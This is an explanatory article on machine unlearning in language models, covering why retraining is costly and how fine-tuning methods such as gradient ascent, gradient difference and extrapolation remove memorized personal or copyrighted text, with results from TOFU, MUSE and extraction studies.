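# Why fine-tuning is the usual way to remove sensitive or copyrighted content from language models

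## What does it mean to remove content from a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers make one by training a neural network on a vast collection of writing, mostly copied from the web, including people's home addresses and novels still under copyright. The model can sometimes reproduce such material when a user asks for it, and the people concerned may demand that this stop. Machine unlearning is the study of how to change a model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Most methods do this by training the model a little further.

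### What training does to a sentence

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position computes a probability for every token that could come next. For example, a model might never have been trained on "Anna Berg lives at 12 Mill Road", a sentence about an invented person. After "Anna Berg lives at 12 Mill", it might give "Road" a probability of 0.3 and "Lane" 0.2, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The model computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Everything it has learned comes from changes to these weights, and it has no separate table of sentences.

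Training measures the model's error on a single token with the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is "Road" and the model gave it a probability of 0.3, the loss is about 1.2; at 0.9 it would be about 0.1, and at 0.01 about 4.6. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens. The gradient is a list with one entry for each weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, which makes "Road" a little more probable the next time. Pretraining, the long first phase, repeats this over trillions of tokens.

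Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a small dataset. It uses the same method as the original training, which computes the gradient of a loss and adjusts the model's weights in small steps. Whoever runs it chooses the texts and decides which outputs the loss should reward.

A training step on the Anna Berg sentence changes weights that the model also uses for other streets, other people called Anna, and English word order. Later steps on other texts change the same weights again. So the model has no separate record of the sentence that an engineer could find and erase.

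### A passage and a fact

A model can retain a text in more than one way, and the difference affects what removal has to achieve. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan, et al., 2025) defines verbatim memorization as reproducing a run of training tokens exactly, and tests for it by giving the model the beginning of a passage and checking whether it produces the rest. In factual memorization, the model reproduces the content in different words, and the test is whether it can answer questions about something it has seen only in documents. An author who objects to copying cares mostly about verbatim memorization, while Anna Berg cares about factual memorization, since any wording that connects her with 12 Mill Road would harm her.

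A model is very unlikely to reproduce a long passage exactly unless it has memorized it, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Even if a model gave each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, it would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used this to measure how much 14 models had memorized from 200 books. They slid a 100-token window along each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50, counting any probability above 0.1% as evidence of memorization.

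Most models had memorized little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was an exception for some titles. About 91% of the first *Harry Potter* novel lay in stretches that the model would reproduce at least once in a hundred tries, compared with 0.4% of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*. Starting from the first few words of the *Harry Potter* novel, the researchers extracted a near-perfect copy of the whole book from the model. The model had memorized only about 0.6% of the sequences in random samples from the same collection of books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) also recovered long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial systems.

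Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization from extraction, two terms that people often use interchangeably. Memorization is a property of the model's weights, and extraction happens when the text appears in the output. Extracting a long enough passage proves that the model memorized it. The usual minimum is 50 tokens (roughly 37 words), because shorter matches can be coincidence. But a model may have memorized text that nobody has managed to extract, so asking for the text and not getting it doesn't prove that it has been removed.

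An address is much shorter than 37 words, so researchers have to look for it in other ways. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.2 for personal details of 28 public figures, including federal judges, and told it not to search the internet. The model returned a precise birthday every time and a consistent home address in 54% of queries. A consistent address may still be wrong, so the 54% may overstate how often the model leaks real addresses.

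Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) provide better controlled evidence in *Hubble*. They trained their own models and inserted invented biographies into the training data. The personal details were still recoverable when they used only paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. At high repetition, an attacker who knew only the person's name could recover more details from the larger paraphrase model than from its exact-copy counterpart. A model can evidently hold a fact without holding any particular sentence that states it. Making "Anna Berg lives at 12 Mill Road" improbable may therefore not change the model's answer to "Which street is Anna Berg's house in?"

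### Why no single weight holds either

A language model may not store a fact in a single place. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested where models retrieve facts using prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They overwrote the model's internal data about Merkel, layer by layer, with data from a prompt about Bill Gates, and searched for a set of layers from which none could be dropped without losing the answer "German". Across 2,000 such facts, the set averaged about 6 layers in Llama 3.1 8B and 8 in Qwen3 8B, counting the input layer. In about 80% of cases, they also found a second, longer route to the same answer. It is unclear whether the models use these backup routes in normal operation, but if they can, blocking one route to a fact might leave another open.

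In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) traced how the Pythia models, whose training data is public, came to memorize passages. The contributions to memorization were also spread across the model, and were strongest in the lower layers. But setting a tiny group of influential weights to zero stopped the model from reciting the sampled passages and barely worsened its predictions on other text. In models of up to a billion parameters, it was enough to intervene on one attention head, a component that lets one position in a text draw on earlier ones.

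One small intervention stopped recall of many unrelated passages, so it probably acted on a shared mechanism for reciting text rather than on a place where one particular novel is stored. A rightsholder wants one book removed, which is different from disabling recitation altogether, and the side effects of disabling recitation are largely unknown.

The strongest evidence for localization concerns people and places. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) identifies single neurons in early layers through which the model retrieves what it has learned about a named entity. Suppressing one of these neurons makes the model lose its recall of that entity, across aliases, misspellings and languages. But each neuron has many weights attached to it, and silencing it affects what the model can recall about a person generally. Removing only the person's address would require a more precise method.

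### The standard for a successful removal

Requests to remove content come mainly from two groups. Individuals invoke data-protection rights, such as the right to erasure in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation or its counterpart in California. Authors and other rightsholders object to the use of their works, and have filed dozens of lawsuits so far. It is less clear what the law requires a developer to do about a model's weights.

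To act on a removal request, an engineer has to assemble a forget set of examples whose influence should be removed and a retain set of examples of what the model should still know or do. The forget set is fairly obvious for a novel but harder to define for a person. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes requests about particular text sequences from requests about a whole entity. Researchers usually reduce an entity to sequences by collecting texts about it, but it can be unclear whether they have collected enough.

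Unlearning is judged against the retrained model, which is a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Exact unlearning produces a model statistically indistinguishable from the retrained one, normally by retraining all or part of the system. Approximate unlearning starts from the existing weights and aims to get close to the retrained model. Because retraining a large model is so expensive, almost all unlearning of language models is approximate, and usually nobody has the retrained model to compare with. Qiu and colleagues instead use a working criterion that the model should no longer memorize the forget set and should preserve everything else.

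The substitute is imperfect because a model retrained without the Anna Berg sentence would still give "Road" a probability of perhaps 0.3 after "12 Mill", since many streets have that name. The right target is therefore 0.3. A model that gives "Road" a probability of nearly zero has overshot, and an observer could infer from the oddly low probability that something had been removed. The standard also concerns behaviour, so a model might come close to it through suppression, meaning that it no longer expresses knowledge its weights still hold.

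Such comparisons usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far apart two models' predictions are. For each possible token, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the first model's probabilities. The result is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. Unlearning methods often apply it to the retain set, comparing the model in training with a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning.

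### How TOFU keeps score

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, worked around the lack of a retrained model by using a small problem. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, each with details such as a birthplace, parents and a genre, and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. Since the authors don't exist, pretrained models contain no information about them. They fine-tuned two models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to remove what a model learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people). *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

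In TOFU, producing the retrained model takes little compute because it is the same pretrained model, fine-tuned only on the authors who are to stay. This is weaker than training from scratch, and it works only because the model learned the material through fine-tuning. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate paradigm from removing what a model learned in pretraining, perhaps from many documents. Most real requests concern material learned in pretraining. TOFU also tests facts, so its scores are more relevant to removing Anna Berg's address than to removing a novel.

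The first score, forget quality, begins with a truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author. One question asks for the genre of the invented Carmen Montenegro, and the answer is historical fiction. The evaluators take a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same format ("romance", for instance), and compute the model's probability for each, adjusted for length:

truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers ÷ probability of the paraphrased right answer

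Suppose a model that has learned the fact assigns a probability of 0.6 to the right answer and an average of 0.15 to the wrong ones. The ratio of wrong to right is then 0.25. A model that hasn't learned the fact assigns similar probabilities to all the answers, so its ratio is closer to 1. Using a paraphrase helps detect a model that has lost the exact sentence but kept the fact.

The evaluators collect these ratios over the whole forget set for both the unlearned and retrained models, then compare the two collections with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each model, the test plots the share of questions whose ratio lies below any given value, then finds the largest vertical gap between the two curves. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both collections came from the same distribution. **Forget quality is this p-value**, and a value above 0.05 counts as meaningful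 forgetting. Before any unlearning, a Llama model that had learned all the authors scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% split.

A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and the test is less likely to find one when the forget set is small. The 1% split has 40 questions, so the curves can lie about 0.3 apart before the p-value drops below 0.05. With the 400 questions of the 10% split, a gap of about 0.1 is enough. The same p-value is therefore weaker evidence of similarity on the smaller split. Cho, Hwang and colleagues, in *Reference-specific unlearning metrics can hide the truth*, add that the p-value depends heavily on which reference answers the evaluators choose.

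None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues first tried scored above 0.05 on the 1% split. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) has since reported 0.99 on that split, close to the maximum of 1.

Some early methods reached a high forget quality on the larger splits but left the models unusable, which is why TOFU has a second score, model utility. It covers three sets of questions at increasing distance from the forgotten material: the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. On each set, the evaluators measure the probability of the right answer, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the right one (ROUGE), and the truth ratio, rescaled so that higher is better. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, an average that one low value pulls down sharply. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average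 of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.31, so a method that ruins the model's memory of real authors can't make up for it by doing well on everything else.

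## Why not retrain the model without the content?

Retraining is the only removal method that is correct by definition, and *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) uses it to define exact unlearning. Nothing in the forget set can influence the new weights, because the new model is never trained on it. But the model could still learn Anna Berg's address from a web page that isn't in the forget set.

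### What one retraining costs

The cost of retraining depends mostly on the model's size. Each of the 6.9-billion-weight research models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) took about 20,000 hours of processor time, or roughly $35,000. The 32-billion-weight model in *Olmo 3* (2025) took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, including later training stages and evaluation, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 (2025) took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million.

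The Grok 4 figure is quite uncertain because it rests on vague public statements by xAI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest models, so outsiders can only estimate what those models cost to train.

Retraining a model is much cheaper than developing it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went to experiments and other research that a developer wouldn't have to repeat.

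Even so, retraining once for each of 100 requests would cost $275 million for a model like Olmo 3 and $49 billion for one like Grok 4. It would keep the Olmo 3 cluster busy for 15 years. A developer could instead collect requests and retrain once a month, which would cost about $5.9 billion a year for Grok 4. Retraining is affordable for a small research model that gets a few requests a year.

### Splitting the data into shards

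The best-known attempt to reduce the computation needed for exact removal is SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, and Aggregated training), introduced in 2021. The developer divides the data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions. Each record influences only one model, so only that model needs retraining to remove it. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) before each one. Retraining can then start from the checkpoint saved just before the slice that contains the record.

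With 10 shards, one request costs at most a tenth of full retraining. But requests for records in random places soon affect most of the shards. Each request misses a given shard with probability 0.9, so 10 requests all miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. On average, 10 requests therefore hit 6.5 of the 10 shards. Ignoring any savings from slices, the expected share of the training that has to be repeated is:

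| Random requests | 10 shards | 100 shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% |

More shards reduce the retraining needed for each request, but *SoK* (2026) points out that they also mean more models to train and maintain. If a language model were split into 100 shards, each of the 100 models would learn from only 1% of the text, which would make it much worse, and all 100 would have to run for every token of output. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) reports that SISA brought large speedups for image classifiers and tabular data but is rarely practical for modern language models.

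A single request can also concern many records. If a web crawl contains 50 copies of a novel, scattered at random over 10 shards, removing the novel means retraining practically everything. The developer could avoid this by finding the copies before training and putting them in the same shard.

Checkpoints can save some retraining even without shards. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) recorded the order of the examples, the random seeds and the step sizes of a training run. To delete some records, he went back to a checkpoint saved before any of them had been used and replayed the rest of the run without them. On a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, the replay's weights matched those from a separate run of the same deletion bit for bit.

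How much this saves depends on where the records are in the run. If *m* records are at random positions, the expected share to replay is about *m*/(*m* + 1), which is half the run for one record and 95% for 20. In the Pythia test, which deleted a random 5% of the records, the replay took 3,136 seconds and the original run took 3,183. The method works only if the developer kept the log and the checkpoints from the start.

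Retraining without a given set of records can produce more than one model. On a smaller Pythia model, Abdullah X left out the same records in three runs that grouped the remaining examples into batches differently, and got three different sets of weights. He also replayed the fine-tuning of a Llama model on TOFU without 400 of its question-answer pairs. The deletion was exact, but the resulting model's forget quality was only about 4 × 10⁻⁸, far below the 0.05 threshold. The low score is weak evidence about whether the deletion worked, because the evaluation used a published reference from a different training run and the model had scored about the same before the deletion.

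### Calculating the change in the weights

Another family of methods tries to calculate how the weights would have differed without the forget set. Suppose that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the gradient over all the data is zero. The gradients of the forget set and the retain set then cancel out. Without the forget set, the weights would settle at a nearby point where the retain set's gradient alone is zero. A Newton step estimates that point:

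new weights = old weights + H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the total loss on the forget set, and H is the Hessian of the total loss on the retain set. The Hessian is a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. In a model with one weight, if g is 2 and H is 50, the weight moves by 0.04. Influence functions, an older tool from statistics, use nearly the same formula to estimate the effect of a single training example.

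But the formula requires inverting the Hessian, which has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, or 98 million terabytes at two bytes each.

In practice, researchers approximate the table. A diagonal approximation keeps one entry per weight, which assumes that changing one weight doesn't affect the gradient for any other. Kronecker-factored approximations keep some of the interactions within a layer but usually assume that the layers are independent of each other. Iterative solvers avoid storing the table by computing only its product with one list of numbers at a time. The common solvers need the loss to curve upwards in every direction, so engineers typically add a constant to the diagonal to ensure this.

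Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, avoid storing the Hessian by using a random sample of the retain set and moving to the new weights by gradient descent. This turns the Newton step into a fine-tuning run. But their theory assumes that the original model is at its loss minimum and has far fewer weights than there are examples in the forget set. A model with 7 billion weights and a forget set of one sentence about Anna Berg is very far from meeting the second assumption.

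The first assumption generally doesn't hold for large language models either, since developers usually stop pretraining before the loss reaches a minimum. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) points out that influence-based methods also treat the model as locally linear, which isn't strictly true of deep networks.

Certified removal adds a formal guarantee to such an update. The developer adds enough random noise during training to mask the error left by the Newton step, so that an observer can hardly tell the result from a model that never saw the data. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) note in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* that such guarantees hold only in specific settings, such as convex models, where any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. It isn't clear how to extend them to fine-tuning all the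 weights of a language model.

### Limiting every record in advance

Differentially private training limits how much any record can influence the model, so removing one later should hardly matter. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 7.4 at ε = 2. Practical versions also allow a tiny extra difference, called δ. The usual procedure computes a separate gradient for each record, shortens any that exceed a fixed length, and adds random noise to the sum.

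The noise and the shortened gradients make the model worse, and a stronger guarantee requires more noise. The model is also less able to learn anything that only a few records contain, which protects Anna Berg's address but also excludes obscure facts that people want the model to learn.

The guarantee weakens when a text is repeated. For a text that appears in 10 records, the factor becomes e^(10ε), which at ε = 2 is about 485 million instead of 7.4 and gives no protection. Differential privacy therefore works much better for a private fact that occurs once than for a novel with many copies online.

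### Modules that a developer can drop

More recent work keeps chosen data in a separate part of the model rather than trying to remove arbitrary records. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) started with a 7-billion-weight model trained on a trillion tokens of public text. They used a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of several subnetworks, or experts. For each of seven further collections, such as news and Reddit posts, they trained one new expert while keeping the public model frozen. They then combined the experts without any joint training on the separate collections.

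No other expert learns from the news collection, so dropping the news expert removes what the model learned from it. When the researchers did this, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on unrelated tasks. The design also sacrifices little quality. The full model averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. A smaller version with four experts scored 47.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

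But each expert is trained on a whole collection, so to remove one news article, the developer has to drop the news expert or retrain it on the rest of its 50 billion tokens. Retraining it would take much less computation than retraining the public model, which was trained on twenty times as many tokens. Neither option, however, removes what the model learned from the public text, and Anna Berg's address is most likely to be on the public web.

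Someone also has to decide which data belongs to which module. *EMO* (2026) criticizes designs like FlexOlmo for needing topic labels across the training data, which can be ambiguous and hard to obtain. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a method that copes with missing labels. They trained a shared network and small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in one run. Labelled virology text always updated the virology module but updated the shared weights only half the time.

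Removal was measured by how much of an ordinary model's training would be enough to reach the same loss on the removed topics, so a lower figure means better removal. With only half of the data labelled, the figure was 60% after dropping the modules, compared with 85% for models trained without the labelled texts. This is probably because a module that has specialized in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology texts. With complete labels, dropping the modules worked almost as well as leaving the data out of training, in models of up to 5 billion weights. The removal isn't exact, because the shared weights also learn from the restricted texts.

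Kuo and colleagues removed much smaller units exactly, but only for material a model learned in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a pretrained model on each unit of data, such as one TOFU author, and added up the resulting weight changes. To remove an author, they repeat that author's short fine-tuning run under identical conditions and subtract the change. Removing 500 units one after another this way takes about 250 times less computation than retraining on the remaining data each time.

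Adding up the changes works badly when there are many. After the changes for all 200 TOFU authors were merged, the model answered questions no better than before fine-tuning. To fix this, the researchers chose a random direction for each weight in advance and let every fine-tuning run move the weight only in that direction. They also stored a mask for each author, recording which weights that author's run had changed, and applied it when the model answered questions about that author. This restored nearly all of the lost performance.

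The masks for 500 units take up about as much space as 16 copies of the model, and answering a question requires knowing which unit it belongs to. The tests used models of at most 1.5 billion weights. More importantly, the method can't remove anything from the underlying pretrained model, which contains most of the disputed content.

Nearly all of these methods require the developer to prepare for removal before training, so they are impractical for a model that is already trained and deployed, as Lizzo and Heck observe. Even a model with removable parts may need some further training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), the developer moves hazardous knowledge into experts that can be cut out before release. To match the strongest unlearning methods on the base model, the researchers followed the cut with a light round of RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning).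 RMU is a form of fine-tuning that pushes the model's internal activations on the unwanted text towards a random direction.

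## How does gradient ascent remove text, and why does it damage the model?

Gradient ascent works on a finished model and needs no preparation before training. It reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights at each step to make a chosen text less probable. A few passes over the text are often enough to stop a model from reproducing it. But the method has no natural stopping point, and too many steps leave the model unable to write sentences.

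### Turning the training loss around

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, were by their own account the first to make a language model unlearn specific sequences of tokens. For a sequence x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the training loss is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens)

Ordinary training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient of L from the weights. Gradient ascent adds it:

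new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of L

Each gradient ascent step on the Anna Berg sentence makes every token less probable given the tokens before it, including "Road" after "Anna Berg lives at 12 Mill".

Jang and colleagues tried this on three GPT-Neo models, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights. They targeted 200-token passages, usually 32 at a time, from a public list of training texts that are fairly easy to extract. They used two measures to decide when the model had forgotten the passages. To measure extraction likelihood, they gave the model openings of every length and computed the share of 10-token runs in its continuation that also appeared in the real one. Memorization accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's most probable next token is correct. They stopped when the averages for both measures fell below those for text the model had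 never seen, which were 5.5% and 34% for the largest model.

They compared the result with two other ways of protecting privacy. One was a decoding method that mixes the model's predictions with a uniform distribution whenever it generates text. The other was training on data without duplicates, for which they used the OPT models.

| Model with 2.7 billion weights | Extraction likelihood | Memorization accuracy | Nine classification tasks | Four dialogue tasks |
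|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, original | 70.4% | 93.4% | 52.3 | 11.5 |
| GPT-Neo after gradient ascent | 1.6% | 31.0% | 51.9 | 11.1 |
| GPT-Neo with private decoding | 0.0% | 24.2% | not applicable | 6.9 |
| OPT | 25.6% | 69.2% | 52.7 | 12.9 |

Gradient ascent did well in this comparison. It took about 11 passes over the passages and, by the researchers' estimate, 3.5 million times less computation than retraining. Private decoding protected the passages even better but badly damaged the model's dialogue ability. The comparison with OPT is less informative because OPT's training data included text that GPT-Neo's did not.

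The damage was greater in the smaller models. The dialogue score of the 125-million-weight model fell from 9.4 to 2.6. Removing 128 passages at once substantially damaged models of every size, while removing them in four successive groups of 32 did almost no damage. The kind of text also mattered. Ten passes over eight Enron emails lowered the middle model's performance on the classification tasks by 0.4 points, while ten passes over eight patent texts lowered it by 4.5.

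One target was a list of a publisher's office addresses. Before unlearning, the middle model completed the list perfectly. Afterwards it reproduced about 3% of the rest, then generated unrelated phrases like "Level one: Just right. Level two: Great. Level three: Awesome."

### Why the push never fades

The damage follows from the formula for a single token. Before it computes probabilities, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. It then exponentiates each score and divides by the sum. If the right token has score z and probability p, then

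log p = z − log(sum of e^score over all tokens)

A small increase in z raises the first term by the same amount and the second by p times that amount. So log p changes at a rate of 1 − p.

In ordinary training, this rate is the strength of the upward push on the token's score. As training raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, the push weakens from 0.9 to 0.1. Gradient ascent pushes the score down with the same strength, so the push grows from 0.1 to 0.9 as p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and it approaches 1 as p approaches zero. Ascent therefore pushes hardest on tokens that the model is already very unlikely to produce.

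The loss also has no maximum. It is 13.8 when p is one in a million and 27.6 when p is one in a trillion. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) likewise gives this missing bound as the reason the method fails to converge. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves that in logistic regression, a much simpler model, the weights move away from their starting point at a steady speed for as long as the ascent continues. With NPO, the alternative it proposes, the distance grows only logarithmically. The proof assumes that the forget examples have little in common with each other.

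The probability that "Road" loses goes to other tokens. By the same calculation, ascent raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. With "Road" at 0.3 and "Lane" at 0.2, a step lowers the score of "Road" by 0.7 units and raises that of "Lane" by 0.2, while a token at 0.001 gains only 0.001. Tokens that are already likely gain the most, so after many steps a single one can take nearly all the probability. This may be why damaged models repeat themselves. Shankar and colleagues also warn that ascent can look successful on standard measures when it has only redistributed the information in the model.

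The model uses the same weights for all its text, so pushing the scores after "12 Mill" further and further eventually affects everything else it writes.

### What a collapsed model writes

Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent on TOFU by training a 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 for ten passes over the forget set. Model utility soon dropped to zero, and forget quality improved briefly before it also fell. They call this pattern catastrophic collapse. Forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step on the 1% split and never reached the 0.05 threshold on the 5% and 10% splits.

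A model that can no longer say anything about an author gets a low score for forgetting because the score measures how closely it resembles the retrained model. The retrained model still answers in fluent English but gets the details wrong, so a model that produces gibberish is very different from it.

Zhang and colleagues print sample answers that show the damage. When asked who the first president of the United States was, the model repeated "narr narr narr" over and over. It gave the same answer about the books of Jaime Vasquez, an invented author it was supposed to remember, and about the parents of Ji-Yeon Park, whom it was supposed to forget.

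Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, had seen similar damage when they used ascent to stop OPT-1.3B from giving harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches, the model printed "### Answer:" over and over when asked which language all Europeans speak. They also found that the loss was a poor measure of progress. It had passed 60 after about 200 batches, when the model was still giving harmful answers in recognizable English. By the time the model stopped giving harmful answers, its answers to ordinary questions had broken down too.

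### Protecting the rest of the model

The simplest remedy is to stop early. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) notes that researchers typically limit ascent to a few passes for this reason, and the thresholds of Jang and colleagues are also a stopping rule. But Zhang and colleagues found that the best moment to stop varied from case to case without a clear pattern. Another option is to slow the ascent. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) trains on both sets and takes smaller steps on the forget set than on the retain set.

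Most methods add a retain term to the objective. In gradient difference, which dates from 2022, the model minimizes

retain loss − forget loss

so that it continues to learn the retain set while it unlearns the rest. A common variant replaces the retain loss with a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference model. The two terms ask for slightly different things. On a retain sentence that ends in "12 Mill Lane", the retain loss rewards only a higher probability for "Lane". The KL penalty also tries to keep "Road" and "Street" where they were.

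Neither term bounds the forget loss. The retain loss can't fall below zero, but the model can always improve its total loss by making the forget set less probable. In Zhang and colleagues' samples, the model trained with gradient difference answered correctly about Jaime Vasquez, who was in the retain set. Asked about the first president, who wasn't, it named George Washington and then produced "narrated by narrative narrator narrative". About Ji-Yeon Park it still produced only "narr narr narr". The retain term seems to best protect the material it covers, and no retain set can cover everything a language model knows.

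Yao and colleagues combined three terms:

total loss = −a × (loss on the unwanted answer) + b × (loss on random answers to the same prompt) + c × (KL penalty on normal prompts)

The numbers a, b and c set the strength of each term. The random answers come from ordinary data and are unrelated to the prompt, but they give the model grammatical sentences to produce instead. The KL penalty preserved normal behaviour better than a plain retain loss did. Using normal data in the same format as the forget set, such as other books when the target is a book, also helped, because the model could otherwise learn to react to the format rather than the content. With these protections in place, the researchers continued for another three to five times as many batches after the forget loss had shot up, rather than stopping early.

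The researchers tested the method on the first *Harry Potter* novel. After they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the book, it continued 81% of their extracts with text close to the original. Unlearning reduced this to 1%, and the figure was the same for extracts left out of the forget set. The model's continuations of other books became only slightly worse.

However, the share of distinct tokens in its *Harry Potter* continuations dropped from 67% to 0.7%, because the model mostly repeated a single character. Yao and colleagues consider this acceptable because they wanted to stop the unwanted output and explicitly did not try to imitate a retrained model. That may be enough for a rightsholder who only wants the copying to end. But a model that had never seen the novel would continue an extract with ordinary prose, so anyone who tried a few passages could tell which book the developer had removed.

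*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) extends the idea of substitute answers by having other models write normal responses to the forget prompts. A tunable rate controls how much the model learns from these responses while it unlearns the originals. The method beat plain gradient ascent on TOFU and on a *Harry Potter* task.

### Does ascent come close to retraining?

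Shankar and colleagues dispute the usual justification for ascent, which is that training lowered the loss on the forget set, so raising it should undo the training. They object that ascent is not the inverse of training. When the model first learned the Anna Berg sentence, the gradient depended on the weights at the time, and all later training built on the result. Ascent uses the gradient at the final weights, which can point in a quite different direction.

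One way to test the justification is to compare ascent with a retrained model. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on MUSE, a benchmark in which a model has to forget a set of BBC news articles. The aim is to match the retrained model's scores, including those on the forgotten articles.

| Llama 2 7B on MUSE | Verbatim recall of forgotten articles | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Knowledge of retained articles |
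|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| Ascent with KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| Extrapolation, α = 2 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 55.2 |
| Extrapolation, α = 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 |

Plain gradient ascent destroyed the model's knowledge of both the articles it was meant to forget and the others. Gradient difference brought knowledge of the forgotten articles close to the retrained model's level, but lost half of what the model knew about the others. Using a KL penalty instead preserved more knowledge of the other articles but removed less knowledge of the forgotten ones.

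The last two rows show the alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, which avoids ascent altogether. They first train the model to memorize the forget set even better, with a KL penalty on the retain set. Then they move every weight in the opposite direction:

new weight = reference weight + α × (reference weight − memorizing weight)

If a weight is 0.50 in the reference model and 0.52 after memorization, α = 4 gives 0.42. Training now lowers a loss that can't fall below zero, and the developer decides afterwards how far to move the weights in the opposite direction.

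This preserved almost all of the retained knowledge. But at α = 4, Huang and colleagues' default, the scores on the forgotten articles were far below the retrained model's, so the method suppressed much more than retraining would have. The scores were closer at α = 2. On TOFU, the default setting reached a forget quality of 0.06, just above the threshold, compared with 0.01 for gradient ascent.

In the same TOFU test, plain ascent barely reduced model utility, from 0.635 to 0.633. That is hard to reconcile with the collapse Zhang and colleagues saw, since both teams used the same step size, batch size and number of passes. Extrapolation also has risks. Huang and colleagues' proof that training converges without collapse applies to the memorizing model, not the final one. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* reports that task vectors, an older method based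 on the same subtraction, damage the model more as a developer handles successive requests.

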